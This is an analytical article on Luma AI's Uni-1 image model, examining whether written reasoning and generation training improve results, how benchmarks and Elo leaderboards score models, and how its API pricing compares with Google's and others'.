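Written reasoning helped most with making new pictures. On WISE, a set of 1,000 prompts that depend on knowledge of the world, it raised the score from 0.58 to 0.73. For example, a prompt might mention Einstein's favourite instrument, which the model has to identify as a violin before drawing it. The gains were smaller on two editing tests that also require knowledge, from 61.5 to 64.1 on KrisBench and from 63.4 to 67.3 on UniREditBench. The 0.21 improvement on WISE that the paper credits to reasoning is measured from the original BAGEL and includes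 0.06 from the extra training.

The real benefit could be somewhat smaller still. Most of the second stage of training used examples with written reasoning, so the model may have come to rely on it, making the images it drew without reasoning worse than they otherwise would have been.

Other models show the same pattern, but the size of the effect varies widely. On RISEBench++ in English, written reasoning raised the original BAGEL from 4.5% to 11.4%. *SenseNova-U1* reports gains from 25.3% to 30% and from 23.9% to 26.9% for two versions of its model on the older RISEBench. Both overall gains are within the margin of error, but one version's logical score rose from 7.1% to 20%, which is outside it. InternVL-U improved from 2.6% to 7.5% in English but only from 2.4% to 2.7% in Chinese. Reasoning usually helps, but it doesn't make a weak image model strong.

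Reasoning done entirely before drawing also can't catch mistakes in the picture, such as fifteen sixes instead of sixteen, because the picture doesn't exist yet, as Wang and colleagues point out. They add a revision step in which the model looks at its first picture, writes down what is wrong and edits it. This raised scores by 0.05 on WISE, 4.1 points on KrisBench and 2.8 on UniREditBench. The gain was larger in versions of the model that were better at editing, presumably because they could fix more of the mistakes they found.

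Luma may mean this kind of revision when it describes reasoning "during" synthesis, but revision doesn't always help. Yang and colleagues tested an editing model called Step1X-Edit on RISEBench++, with reasoning alone and with reasoning plus a reflection step. Adding reflection lowered its English score from 14.1% to 13.1% and raised its Chinese score from 10.8% to 11.1%, so it had no clear effect.

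### Must the image model do its own reasoning?

These experiments support reasoning before drawing, but not Luma's stronger claim that the same model should do both. A separate language model could write the plan and pass it to the image model.

Hu and colleagues tried this with GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst by having another model rewrite each GenOlympiad prompt before the image model received it. The test's strict score is the percentage of tasks in which the picture meets every requirement. To check a picture of dice, for instance, a judge model marks each die with a box, and an ordinary program counts the boxes and adds up the numbers.

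The image model scored 14.9 with the original prompts. With prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, it scored 33.0, well above the 23.9 of Nano Banana Pro, the best image model without such help. Rewriting with PromptEnhancer-32B, a model made for the purpose, left the score almost unchanged at 15.1. As a further comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol drew pictures without any image model, by writing code for a web page. The strict scores, overall and on four of the nine skills, were:

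| Skill | Original prompt | PromptEnhancer-32B rewrites | GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites | GPT-5.6 Sol draws with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 14.9 | 15.1 | 33.0 | 37.5 |
| Unstated calculations | 6.5 | 15.2 | 55.8 | 53.3 |
| Text in the picture | 30.4 | 26.9 | 62.2 | 62.5 |
| Quantity and precision | 13.2 | 16.7 | 24.3 | 31.6 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 18.4 | 8.9 | 12.5 | 28.2 |

The first row of skills covers tasks like the 23 dice, where the prompt implies a calculation but doesn't give the result. On these tasks, the rewritten prompts did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol's own code. The language model can do the calculation and put the result in a sentence, so the image model only has to follow that sentence.

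So reasoning outside the image model can more than double its score, but only if the reasoner is good enough. The quality of the plan seems to matter more than where it comes from. Hu and colleagues leave out any task where the judge can't locate the objects reliably, so the columns don't cover exactly the same tasks, but this is unlikely to explain a jump from 6.5 to 55.8.

GenOlympiad is easy for a pipeline in one respect, because its tasks start from text alone and the planner has no photograph to describe badly. Yang and colleagues tested a pipeline on image edits, where Luma's objection should be stronger. They added a planner, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, to FLUX.2 Klein 9B, a small open image model from Black Forest Labs. The planner used the source picture and the instruction to infer what the result should look like, then wrote a new prompt for the image model. On RISEBench++ in English, this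 alone raised the share of cases solved from 12.9% to 40.5%.

Two more additions completed the system, called RISE-Agent. The first was a set of tools, including a maze and sudoku solver and programs that draw exact lines or replace labels. The tools raised the logical score from 14% to 32%, but the spatial score fell from 48% to 37.5%, probably because these programs don't suit photographs. The second was a separate model that checked each result and could trigger corrections or a new plan. The overall score rose to 42.6% with the tools and 48% with the checker.

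Uni-1's 45.2% is within the margin of error of that 48%, so a pipeline built around a small image model, with no extra training, matched Uni-1 in English. In Chinese, the pipeline scored 40.3%, below Uni-1's 48.6%. It also needs several calls to large models for one picture, so it is probably slower than a single request to Uni-1. The four other pipelines in the test did poorly, scoring between 3.5% and 21.8% on English cases with a single source picture.

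### What a handover could lose

Luma's reply is its argument about lost context, and the company writes of problem-solving that "fractured pipelines cannot achieve".

The spatial scores on GenOlympiad give this some support. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28.2 when it drew the scenes in code. When it described them to the image model instead, the score was 12.5, lower than the image model's score with the original prompts. The language model evidently understood some of the geometry but couldn't convey it in words. The image model may also be at fault, since it might be unable to draw certain arrangements however well a prompt describes them.

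On RISEBench++, by contrast, a planner that wrote only text raised FLUX.2 Klein's spatial score from 22% to 48%. The results probably differ because the image model in that test also had the source picture, so the plan didn't have to describe the whole scene.

In the notation of the bicycle example, where s is the photograph, c the instruction, r the written plan and y the finished picture, the possible loss is the conditional mutual information

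I(y; s, c | r)

This measures how much someone who already had the plan could still learn about the right picture from the photograph and instruction. It is close to zero for the dice, because "sixteen sixes and seven fives" covers everything that matters, but large for the Boston Terrier in Luma's pet picture. A pipeline that also passes on the photograph and instruction avoids the loss, so Luma would have to show that a separate image model uses the same material less well.

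An experiment could test this by comparing four ways of making the same edits:

1. A unified model draws directly from the photograph and instruction.
2. The same model writes a plan, then draws from the photograph, instruction and plan.
3. The same model draws from its plan alone, without the photograph or instruction.
4. A separate image model of similar size, trained on the same pictures, draws from the photograph, instruction and the unified model's plan.

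If the model does better with a plan than without one, reasoning helps. If it does worse when given only the plan, a text-only handover loses information. Neither result would show that one network is better than two, which would require the unified model to beat the separate image model when both have the same photograph, instruction and plan.

Another useful test would give the unified model a plan from a stronger language model. If that improved its pictures more than unification did, a company with a limited budget would do better to buy a good planner than to train a single model for both jobs. With 1,000 cases, the experiment could detect differences of about four or five points. Luma could run every version except the fourth on the current Uni-1.

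## Does learning to draw help a model to see?

Luma's second research claim is that learning to generate images "materially improves" a model's fine-grained understanding of the regions, objects and layouts in the pictures it receives. The evidence is a single comparison on ODinW-13, a test of finding objects in pictures, where the full Uni-1 scored 46.2 and a variant trained without image generation scored 43.9. If Luma is right, even a company that only wants a model to understand images would have a reason to train it to generate them.

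### Why it might help, and why it might not

"A red bicycle leaning against a wall" is a correct caption wherever the bicycle stands and however large it is, so a model can learn to write it without learning exactly where the back wheel ends. To draw the scene, the model has to decide where the wheel ends, because every patch in that area must show wheel, wall or the edge between them. A picture also gives the model more to learn from, since a large one takes thousands of tokens and the caption takes perhaps ten.

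Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence that learning to generate images helps a model to see. In *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, they trained small models with and without image generation, froze them, and measured how well their internal features could be used to outline objects and estimate depth. Models that had also learned to generate images had better features for both tasks, mainly in their early and middle layers.

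The main argument against is that drawing and seeing compete for a network's limited parameters. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta and the University of Oxford, measured this competition on text using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Learning to generate plain coloured backgrounds alongside text lowered perplexity by 0.211, but learning to generate natural photographs raised it by 0.075.

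Seeing and drawing may also work best with different image tokens, as Bie and colleagues argue, and with different processing inside the network. *AIA* (2025) reports that even in a single autoregressive model, text and image tokens interact differently when the model interprets an image than when it draws one.

### How ODinW-13 scores a model

ODinW stands for "Object Detection in the Wild", though Luma writes "Open Detection". The model gets a picture and a list of categories, and has to return a labelled box around every matching object. The vocabulary is open, meaning the categories come from the prompt rather than a fixed list built into the model.

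A box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with the true one. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a dog fills a box of 100×100 pixels, and the model returns a box of the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the overlap is 0.67. The model's box is correct if the test requires 0.5, but not if it requires 0.75. Researchers commonly score a model at ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 and average the results, so boxes that fit more closely earn a higher score.

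Now suppose there are four dogs and the model returns five boxes, three of them correct. Its precision, the share of its boxes that are correct, is 3/5. Its recall, the share of the dogs that it found, is 3/4. Average precision combines the two. The scorer ranks the boxes by the model's confidence, goes down the list, and notes the precision each time it reaches a correct box. If the order is right, right, wrong, right, wrong, those values are 1, 1 and 0.75, and the dog that the model missed adds a zero:

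average precision = (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 ≈ 0.69

Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of the average precision scores for all categories. The ODinW-13 score is the mean mAP across the benchmark's 13 datasets, and published scores are out of 100.

Luma says it followed the protocol in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of Alibaba models that read images. The Qwen team put all of a dataset's categories in the prompt at once, to make the results comparable with those of specialised detectors, and set the confidence of every box to 1.0, which removes the ranking. If the scorer treats the five boxes as a tie, the result is precision times recall, or 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, compared with 0.69 for the ranked list. Leaving out the two wrong boxes would raise it to 0.75. A model's score therefore depends on how readily it reports doubtful objects as well as on how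 well it sees.

### Uni-1 among models built to read images

VentureBeat lists scores from Luma's chart for Uni-1, its understanding-only variant, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-Thinking. The last two scores also appear in Alibaba Cloud's February 2026 announcement, *Qwen3.5*, which Luma cites for its protocol. Luma therefore probably copied them rather than running the models itself. The table below adds three more Alibaba models.

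| Model | ODinW-13 (mAP) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B Instruct | 48.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 |
| **Uni-1** | **46.2** |
| **Uni-1 without generation training** | **43.9** |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 43.2 |

Matching Gemini 3 Pro is a good result for a model that Luma sells for making pictures. But the Qwen3-VL model that Uni-1 beat by three points was the Thinking version, which reasons in writing before it answers. The Instruct version, which answers directly, beat Uni-1 by 2.4 points, and even the Instruct model with 4 billion parameters beat it. At all six sizes the Qwen team tested, the Thinking version scored 4.8 to 8.8 points lower on ODinW-13 than the Instruct version.

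### What a gap of 2.3 points can establish

VentureBeat called the gap between the two Uni-1 variants "direct evidence" that learning to create images makes the model better at understanding them. The gap is better evidence than a comparison with another company's model, because Luma presumably kept most of the design the same. But it shows only that one model trained to generate images beat one that wasn't on this test. Luma hasn't published the details needed to tell whether learning to generate images caused the difference.

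The most important of these is what the understanding-only variant did while the full model was learning to draw. There are at least three possibilities:

- It trained on the same understanding data and then stopped. The full model would then have had more training and seen more pictures, either of which could explain the gap.
- It spent the extra time on more understanding data. This would make Luma's result more impressive, since drawing would have beaten additional practice at the very skill being tested.
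- It saw the same extra pictures but learned to describe them. Only this version would separate the effect of drawing a picture from the effect of seeing it.

Chance also affects the scores, because training the same model twice gives slightly different results. If the scores have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. A gap of 2.3 points is therefore outside the usual 95% margin only if σ is below about 0.8 (1.96 × √2 × σ < 2.3). Luma reports no repeated runs, so σ is unknown. The Qwen3-VL Instruct models scored 43.4 with 2 billion parameters, 48.2 with 4 billion, 44.7 with 8 billion and 46.6 with 32 billion. Those models differ in size, so their scores can't be used to estimate σ, but scores on this test evidently move by more than 2.3 points for reasons unrelated to drawing.

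Luma also gives only the average. If the 13 datasets count equally, a gain of 30 points on one and none on the other twelve would produce the same 2.3-point gain. For a fair comparison, both variants also need to have reasoned before answering or both answered directly, since switching between these methods changed every Qwen model's score by at least 4.8 points.

### Drawing the same pictures, or describing them

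Wu and colleagues ran the third kind of comparison, using geometry. They trained one model on geometry and maths problems, and a second on the same problems plus the tasks of drawing and editing geometric diagrams. A third model got the same extra diagrams as the second but learned to describe them, or the changes between them, in words. The scores on four tests of solving problems from pictures were:

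| Training | Geometry3K | PGPS9K | MathVerse | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems only | 59.90 | 72.40 | 60.13 | 71.80 |
| Problems and describing diagrams | 63.56 | 73.90 | 59.11 | 73.60 |
| Problems and drawing diagrams | 65.39 | 73.40 | 63.15 | 74.30 |

Drawing helped on all four tests, and on three of them it helped more than describing did. These results support Luma's claim, but they also show the problem with Luma's own comparison.

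On Geometry3K, describing the diagrams produced 3.7 points of the 5.5-point gain, so about two thirds of the apparent benefit of drawing came from the extra diagrams.

*UniMore* (2026) reports a comparison closer to the second kind, between different ways of adapting an existing unified model. Training the model only to generate images improved all three of its understanding scores, so learning to draw can evidently help a model to see. In this case, though, training it only to understand images did as well on one score and better on the other two.

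### Experiments that found no benefit, or harm

The Meta and Oxford team kept the understanding data fixed at 50 billion tokens and added between zero and 200 billion tokens of image generation data. They then gave every model the same further training in answering questions about pictures. Across 16 tests, including a group on spatial and other strongly visual skills, the scores varied slightly with no clear trend. Even four times as much generation data as understanding data neither helped nor did much harm. The team used one fixed random seed, so chance could hide small effects here too.

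*LongCat-Next* (2026) is especially relevant because its model, like Uni-1, predicts text and image tokens autoregressively. One version trained on 100 billion tokens of understanding data, and another on 50 billion each of understanding and generation data. After an adjustment for the smaller amount of understanding data, their understanding losses (a measure of prediction error) differed by only 0.006. The larger benefit was to generation, where the mixed model's loss was 0.02 lower than that of a model trained only to generate.

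A smaller experiment in *UnifiedVisual* (2025) produced a conflicting result. With the understanding data fixed at 120,000 examples, adding more generation data steadily improved the model's score on POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture. The researchers designed the dataset so that the two kinds of example would reinforce each other, which may explain the difference.

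The design of the network can decide whether drawing helps or harms. Wu and colleagues started from the same small language model and compared three arrangements. These are the average scores on nine tests of strongly visual and spatial skills:

| Arrangement | Understanding only | With generation |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens share one network | 60.72 | 61.77 |
| All image tokens use a separate branch | 59.54 | 57.49 |
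| Only images being drawn use a separate branch | 60.72 | 62.38 |

The first and third rows start at the same score because the two arrangements are the same network when there is nothing to draw. In the second row, drawing took over the image branch and understanding got worse. Scores on tests of reading documents and charts fell even more, from 66.84 to 62.11.

Luma's description of Uni-1 best fits the first row, where seeing improved by about one point but drawing got worse. A score that estimates how much people would like the pictures was 5.92, compared with 7.05 for a model trained only to generate. Luma has published no generation-only variant of Uni-1, so it isn't known whether the 2.3-point gain came with a similar drop in drawing quality. Wu and colleagues' models generate images with a method related to diffusion, and the team left fully autoregressive models to future work.

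Developers can adjust this trade-off. *Unified Autoregressive Visual Generation and Understanding with Continuous Tokens* (2025) describes a model trained to minimise, in simplified form,

total loss = generation loss + λ × understanding loss

With a large enough λ, the model wrote better captions than one trained on understanding alone, but its pictures got worse. A single comparison like Luma's shows only one point in this trade-off.

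### Which kinds of seeing improve

The results are easier to reconcile if drawing helps with some visual skills and not others. The Meta and Oxford team tested this with computer-generated scenes of simple objects. They removed a concept, such as the colour yellow, from every caption and question but left it in the drawing tasks. The model learned to draw yellow objects, yet did no better on questions about them than a model trained without the colour. When the team restored yellow to all the training data, the model that had drawn it was much faster at learning to answer those questions. Across the colours and shapes tested, its average accuracy during this further training was 0.13 to 0.27 higher.

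So learning to draw seems to give a model knowledge that it can't use to answer questions until further training connects that knowledge to words. The team expects this to matter most for tasks that depend on boundaries, depth and perspective, and least for tasks that only require recognising what a picture shows.

Other results fit that pattern. When Wu and colleagues added drawing tasks about 3D space, such as predicting how a room looks from a new camera position, the average score on nine tests of spatial understanding rose from 57.15 to 59.01. In *Generation Enhances Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models via Multi-Representation Generation* (2026), learning to generate ordinary pictures did not improve a small model's understanding. When the model also learned to generate depth maps, which record how far away each part of a scene is, its score on a test of spatial relations rose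 from 59.00 to 60.39.

*UniG2U-Bench* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared released unified models with the image-reading models they were built from. The unified models were generally worse at understanding, but did better on some tasks involving space, visual illusions or several rounds of reasoning. The models in each pair differ in more than generation training, so this is weaker evidence that generation training caused the differences in performance.

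ODinW-13 tests how well a model draws boxes around objects, which depends on knowing where their edges are, so it is one of the tests where learning to draw is more likely to bring a real gain. That makes Luma's result believable, but also a poor guide to the rest of visual understanding. In Wu and colleagues' shared network, generation training raised the average score for reading documents and charts only from 71.96 to 72.12. Running both Uni-1 variants on document and chart tests would show how far Luma's claim extends.

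## How does Uni-1 compare on quality, price and speed?

Tests like RISEBench measure whether a picture meets a requirement. Advertisers also need people to like the picture, which is usually measured by blind vote. Each voter on a website sees two pictures that different models made from the same request and picks the better one without seeing the models' names. A formula then turns many thousands of votes on different pairs into one score per model.

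### What an Elo score means

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the formula to rate chess players. It predicts how often a model will beat one with a higher score:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

Two models with equal scores should each win half the votes when compared with each other. A model 100 points behind should win 36%, one 200 points behind 24%, and one 400 points behind 9%.

The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 500 points to every score wouldn't change them. Each voting site can therefore choose its own scale. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, fixes the score of FLUX.2 [dev], an open model from Black Forest Labs, at 1000. Arena, a public voting site, uses a different scale, and its leading image models score well above 1300. Scores from the two sites therefore can't be compared with each other.

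Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a Bradley–Terry fit, which finds the set of scores that makes all the recorded votes as likely as possible. It uses the same win-rate formula. The number of votes determines how precise a score is. For a model with n votes, mostly against opponents of similar strength, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × (400 / ln 10) × 2/√n ≈ 681/√n

With 5,542 votes, for example, the margin is about 9 points either way, so a 5-point lead between two models with that many votes each could easily be due to chance.

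### Luma's own preference results

Luma AI ranks Uni-1 first in human preference overall, in style and editing, and in reference-based generation. It ranks the model second in the fourth category, text-to-image, which Google's Nano Banana leads, according to The Decoder. These claims date from Uni-1's public release in March.

Luma's product page gives no scores or vote counts, doesn't identify the voters, and lists neither the prompts nor the other models. Luma's technical page on Uni-1 doesn't mention the votes. So nobody outside Luma can tell whether any of the first places was a clear win or a tie, or whether the prompts favoured the kind of work Luma trained the model to do.

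The votes probably didn't come from Arena. The single-image editing board that Arena (2026) published on 2 March had 39 models, none from Luma. Arena added Uni-1.1 and Uni-1.1 Max on 5 May, and its editing board a week later had only two Luma entries, so the original Uni-1 apparently never competed there. Luma most likely ran the vote itself or paid someone to run it.

In its API announcement on 5 May, Luma AI wrote that it was a "top 3 lab" on Arena, and in the next paragraph that Uni-1 "currently ranks #1" in the same three categories as in March. A reader could reasonably take both claims to be about Arena, but no Luma model ranked first there in either image generation or editing.

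### How an eighth-placed model can belong to a "top 3 lab"

"Top 3 lab" counts companies instead of models. These were the first nine places for single-image editing on 12 May, according to Arena:

| Place | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI | 1467 |
| 2 | OpenAI | 1393 |
| 3 | Google | 1387 |
| 4 | Google | 1386 |
| 5 | Google | 1386 |
| 6 | OpenAI | 1373 |
| 7 | xAI | 1356 |
| **8** | **Luma AI** | **1336** |
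| 9 | xAI | 1329 |

Luma's better model, presumably Uni-1.1 Max, ranked eighth. Six of the seven models above it came from two companies, so Luma ranked fourth among companies, not third as it had claimed.

The claim was probably true on the day Luma made it. Arena added a new xAI model, grok-imagine-image-quality, on 6 May, the day after the announcement. This is very likely the model in seventh place, because that model had by far the fewest votes of xAI's four entries. Without it, xAI's best score would be 1329, and Luma would move up to third.

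The same reconstruction works for text-to-image. As of 3 June, Arena ranked Luma's two new models 10th and 12th out of 66, with scores of 1191 and 1175. Six companies were ahead: OpenAI, Reve, Google, Microsoft, xAI and Ideogram. Four of them were ahead because of models Arena had added since 5 May, including two added on 3 June. Without these models, only OpenAI and Google remain above Luma, which matches the order given in Machine Heart's *Luma’s Uni‑1.1 API Launch*. Luma's third place was narrow, though, because an older Microsoft model was only eight points behind Luma's, within the combined margin of error.

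Luma's scores held up over the following weeks while its rivals improved. On 22 May, Arena ranked its models 9th and 11th for single-image editing, with scores of 1339 and 1315. Both scores were slightly higher than ten days earlier, but the better model had dropped a place because xAI had added another version. Microsoft improved fastest. Its new model ranked third for text-to-image on 26 May, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.5 launches at No. 3 on Arena* (2026). Eleven weeks later, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reported that the next version ranked second and scored 79 points higher than the earlier model. With that gap, voters should prefer the newer Microsoft model to the older one about 61% of the time.

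### The rankings in autumn 2026

In late September, Uni-1.1 Max was 33rd of 165 models on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, with a score of 1014. The standard Uni-1.1 was 49th, with 993. OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst was first, with 1195. The leaderboard lists both Luma models as "UNI 1", the name Luma's API uses for the upgraded model, but the release date and prices match Uni-1.1.

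Many models in the middle of the leaderboard have nearly the same score, so exact ranks matter less than gaps in score. Artificial Analysis estimates that Uni-1.1 Max could plausibly rank anywhere from 25th to 38th.

On Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard* Uni-1.1 Max was 20th of 79 models with 1068, and the standard version was 28th with 1039. The win rates below follow from the formula and the scores on the two boards:

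| Uni-1.1 Max against | Text-to-image gap | Expected win rate | Editing gap | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | 181 behind | 26% | 113 behind | 34% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 110 behind | 35% | 40 behind | 44% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 91 behind | 37% | 34 behind | 45% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 86 behind | 38% | 31 behind | 46% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 9 behind | 49% | 33 ahead | 55% |

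Relative to each of the other models in the table, Uni-1.1 Max does better at editing than at text-to-image. Its percentile rank is lower for editing (20th of 79, compared with 33rd of 165 for text-to-image), but that comparison is misleading because the text-to-image board includes many more old models, some from 2022.

Arena's most recent snapshots cover narrower categories. On 16 November, Arena ranked Uni-1.1 Max 18th of 48 for edits that use several images. That snapshot shows scores only for the top 15, which range from 1527 to 1346, so Uni-1.1 Max was at least 181 points behind the leader and should win at most 26% of votes against it. On 29 November, Arena ranked it 27th of 88 for text-to-image prompts about art. These leaderboards differ from the May and June ones, so the drop in rank is only a rough guide to how far Luma has fallen behind.

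The result with several images is more disappointing because combining references is one of Luma's most advertised features. Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro were both ahead of Uni-1.1 Max in that category, and they were already on sale when Luma claimed first place for reference-based generation. Luma's category may have been different, but its name suggests a similar task.

### Why the results differ so much

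One explanation is that newer models would have pushed a model near the top in March down the rankings by September, even if the model itself hadn't changed. By the release dates on the Artificial Analysis text-to-image board, 16 of the 32 models above Uni-1.1 Max came out after May. Twelve came out before May, and ten of those were already available when Luma published its claims in March.

So only about half of the models ahead of it are newer. GPT Image 1.5 is the clearest example of an older model that leads. Luma's second place for text-to-image implies that Uni-1 beat GPT Image 1.5, if that model was in the comparison. But on Artificial Analysis, GPT Image 1.5 leads even the improved and more expensive Uni-1.1 Max by 91 points. Newer competition explains much more in editing, where 13 of the 19 models ahead of Uni-1.1 Max came out after May. Only five came out before May, and one of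 those leads by a single point.

The voters also differ. Arena relies on the people who use its site. Artificial Analysis used to count public votes too, but of the votes cast since the start of 2026 it counts only those from a panel recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. All its editing votes on Uni-1.1 therefore come from paid panellists, who may care less than Arena's users whether a picture exactly matches the request.

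Artificial Analysis' *Luma UNI 1 Max* shows 20 of the prompts used for text-to-image. Most are a single line describing a simple scene, such as a misty lake at dawn, friends eating street tacos or an oil portrait of an elderly sailor. These prompts leave little for a model to work out, so reasoning before drawing is unlikely to help much and the vote depends mostly on looks. A few are more demanding, including an impossible one that specifies nine people on a stage, half of them in black and the others in blue.

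Voters can check an edit against the original picture and the instruction, which are the same for both models. A model that makes the right change and leaves everything else alone has an advantage even if its style is ordinary. This might be why Uni-1.1 does relatively well at editing, and it would fit Uni-1's strong results on RISEBench++, which also tests edits. Luma may also have trained the model more on edits, and the votes don't show which explanation is right.

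Finally, the votes may not all concern the same product. Luma made its claims before it released the API, so if its voters saw pictures from the app, they were partly rating the app's agents. The web version of Uni-1.1 still relied on agents in May, according to The Decoder's *Luma opens Uni-1.1 image model API*, whereas developers who use the API get the model without them.

### The Uni-1.1 API

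Through the API, a developer can generate a new picture with up to nine reference images, or edit an existing picture with up to eight, since the picture being edited counts toward the limit of nine.

A developer's program sends a request and immediately gets back a job number. It then checks every two or three seconds until the job is finished, and downloads the picture from a link that works for an hour. Luma's *FAQ* for developers sets out the other limits:

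- Each request produces one picture. A developer who wants ten variations has to send ten requests, though they can run at the same time.
- There is no way to mark the area that an edit should affect. The user has to describe it in words.
- There is no seed, the number that many image generators use to reproduce a picture exactly. The same prompt gives a different picture each time.
- Text in a picture is most reliable below about 20 characters, and longer passages may come out partly garbled.

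An optional setting makes the model search the web for pictures before it draws, which Luma recommends for real landmarks, products and public figures.

The same document describes the model as optimised for English and advises developers to translate their prompts into English first. This is surprising, since Uni-1 solved slightly more RISEBench++ cases in Chinese than in English. Luma's launch post promotes the model's handling of Chinese, Japanese and Arabic text inside images, which is a separate skill from understanding prompts in those languages.

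Luma listed eight companies as committed to the API at launch, including the design marketplace Envato and Magnific (formerly Freepik). Several of them, including Krea and Fal, also offer their own image models, so Uni-1.1 is one of many options for them.

### From nine cents to four

In March, Luma priced Uni-1 by the token. Output images cost $45.45 per million tokens, and each counts as 2,000 tokens:

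2,000 × $45.45 / 1,000,000 = $0.0909

Input images cost $1.20 per million tokens, so each reference image added $0.0024. A picture with eight references cost $0.0909 + 8 × $0.0024 = $0.1101. Written reasoning cost $3 per million tokens, so 1,000 tokens of it would have added only $0.003.

Price per token is a poor basis for comparison because each company decides how many tokens to charge for. A reply in the Google developer forum thread *Pricing of nano banana?* quotes Google's pricing note for Nano Banana Pro. Google charges $120 per million output tokens, over two and a half times Luma's rate, but counts a picture of up to 2048×2048 pixels as only 1,120 tokens, so each picture costs $0.134, about one and a half times Luma's price. For Nano Banana 2, the two official price lists compared in *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Preview* both give $60 per million image tokens.

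With the API in May, Luma switched to a price per picture and cut it by more than half. Luma's *Pricing*, part of the API's documentation, set $0.0404 for a picture from Uni-1.1 and $0.10 for one from Uni-1.1 Max. References became slightly more expensive, at $0.003 each. Here are the prices for a 2048×2048 picture without references, with Google's as VentureBeat reported them in March:

| Model | Price at 2048×2048 |
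|---|---|
| Uni-1 (March) | $0.0909 |
| Uni-1.1 (May) | $0.0404 |
| Uni-1.1 Max (May) | $0.10 |
| Nano Banana 2 | $0.101 |
| Nano Banana Pro | $0.134 |

In March, Uni-1 was 10% cheaper than Nano Banana 2 at this size and 32% cheaper than Nano Banana Pro. Nano Banana Pro cost as much at 1024×1024 as at this size, but Nano Banana 2 was cheaper than Uni-1 for smaller pictures, at about $0.067 for 1024×1024 and $0.045 for 512×512. Luma charges the same for every picture regardless of size, so a customer who needs only small ones pays for resolution they don't use.

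By November, Luma's *Pricing* page listed prices in credits instead of dollars: 14 for an image from Uni-1.1, 34 for one from Uni-1.1 Max, and 1 for each reference image. At May's rate of about $0.003 per credit, the prices hadn't changed, but a credit's value now depends on the customer's plan. Luma had also promised by then not to train its models on any API customer's data. In May, the pricing page had offered that guarantee only to customers who reserved capacity.

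Reserving capacity costs more per picture. In May, one unit cost $3,800 a month and allowed one Uni-1.1 request per minute. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so the lowest cost per picture was $0.088, more than twice the ordinary price. A customer who used the capacity half the time would pay $0.176 per picture. The minimum was eight units, or $30,400 a month. In return, customers get a guaranteed speed and don't compete with other users at busy times.

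### Is Max worth two and a half times the price?

Luma recommends Uni-1.1 Max for finished advertising images and other work where redoing an image is expensive. Max costs 2.5 times as much as the standard model. A unit of reserved capacity allows only 0.4 Max requests per minute, so Max probably also takes about 2.5 times as much computing.

Judging by the votes, Max seems slightly better than the standard model in quality. On Artificial Analysis, it leads by 21 points for text-to-image and 29 for editing, so it should win 53% and 54% of votes between the two. The gaps on Arena in May and June give almost the same percentages, assuming Max is the higher of Luma's two entries.

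The cost of a usable picture is the price per picture divided by the share the designer keeps. A designer who keeps one in five pictures from the standard model pays $0.0404 / 0.2 = $0.20 for each usable one. To match that, Max would have to produce a usable picture half the time. A 54% win rate makes such a large difference unlikely, but doesn't rule it out, because votes only record which picture is better, not whether either is good enough. For most work, it's probably sensible to make several pictures with the standard model and pick the best, unless the time spent looking through them costs more than the pictures.

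### "Less than half the price"

Luma's launch post claimed "less than half the price and latency of comparable models", without naming any. The price claim is true of the standard model, Uni-1.1, against Google's two main models at 2048×2048. Uni-1.1 cost 40% as much as Nano Banana 2 and 30% as much as Nano Banana Pro. Google charges less than Luma for reference images, and with nine of them the claim holds only against Nano Banana Pro. An image with nine references cost $0.0674 on Uni-1.1, about $0.144 on Nano Banana Pro and a little over $0.10 on Nano Banana 2.

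Uni-1.1 Max cost about the same as Google's Nano Banana 2 and three quarters as much as Nano Banana Pro, so the half-price claim is false for Max against both. Max cost slightly less than half as much as OpenAI's GPT Image 2 at its high setting, which Artificial Analysis lists at $0.211 for a 1024×1024 picture. Luma's Arena position rested mainly on Max, its higher-scoring model, so a customer couldn't get that quality at half Google's prices. In May, The Decoder judged both versions' prices to be in line with Google's and OpenAI's.

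By late September the comparison was much less favourable to Luma. Artificial Analysis gives every price for a picture at 1024×1024 with default settings. Luma's are the exception in practice, since its price also covers 2048×2048:

| Model | Price per picture | Text-to-image score | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst (max) | $0.211 | 1195 | 1181 |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | $0.039 | 1148 | 1135 |
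| Nano Banana 2 | $0.067 | 1124 | 1108 |
| Muse Image | $0.010 | 1112 | 1117 |
| MAI-Image-2.6-Flash | $0.020 | 1105 | 1125 |
| **Uni-1.1 Max** | **$0.100** | **1014** | **1068** |
| **Uni-1.1** | **$0.040** | **993** | **1039** |

Meta's Muse Image cost a tenth as much as Uni-1.1 Max and scored 98 points higher for text-to-image. In all, six models cost less than the standard Uni-1.1 and scored higher than Max on both boards. One of them, xAI's grok-imagine-image at $0.02, dates from January, so Luma had at least one cheaper rival of similar quality before it launched the API.

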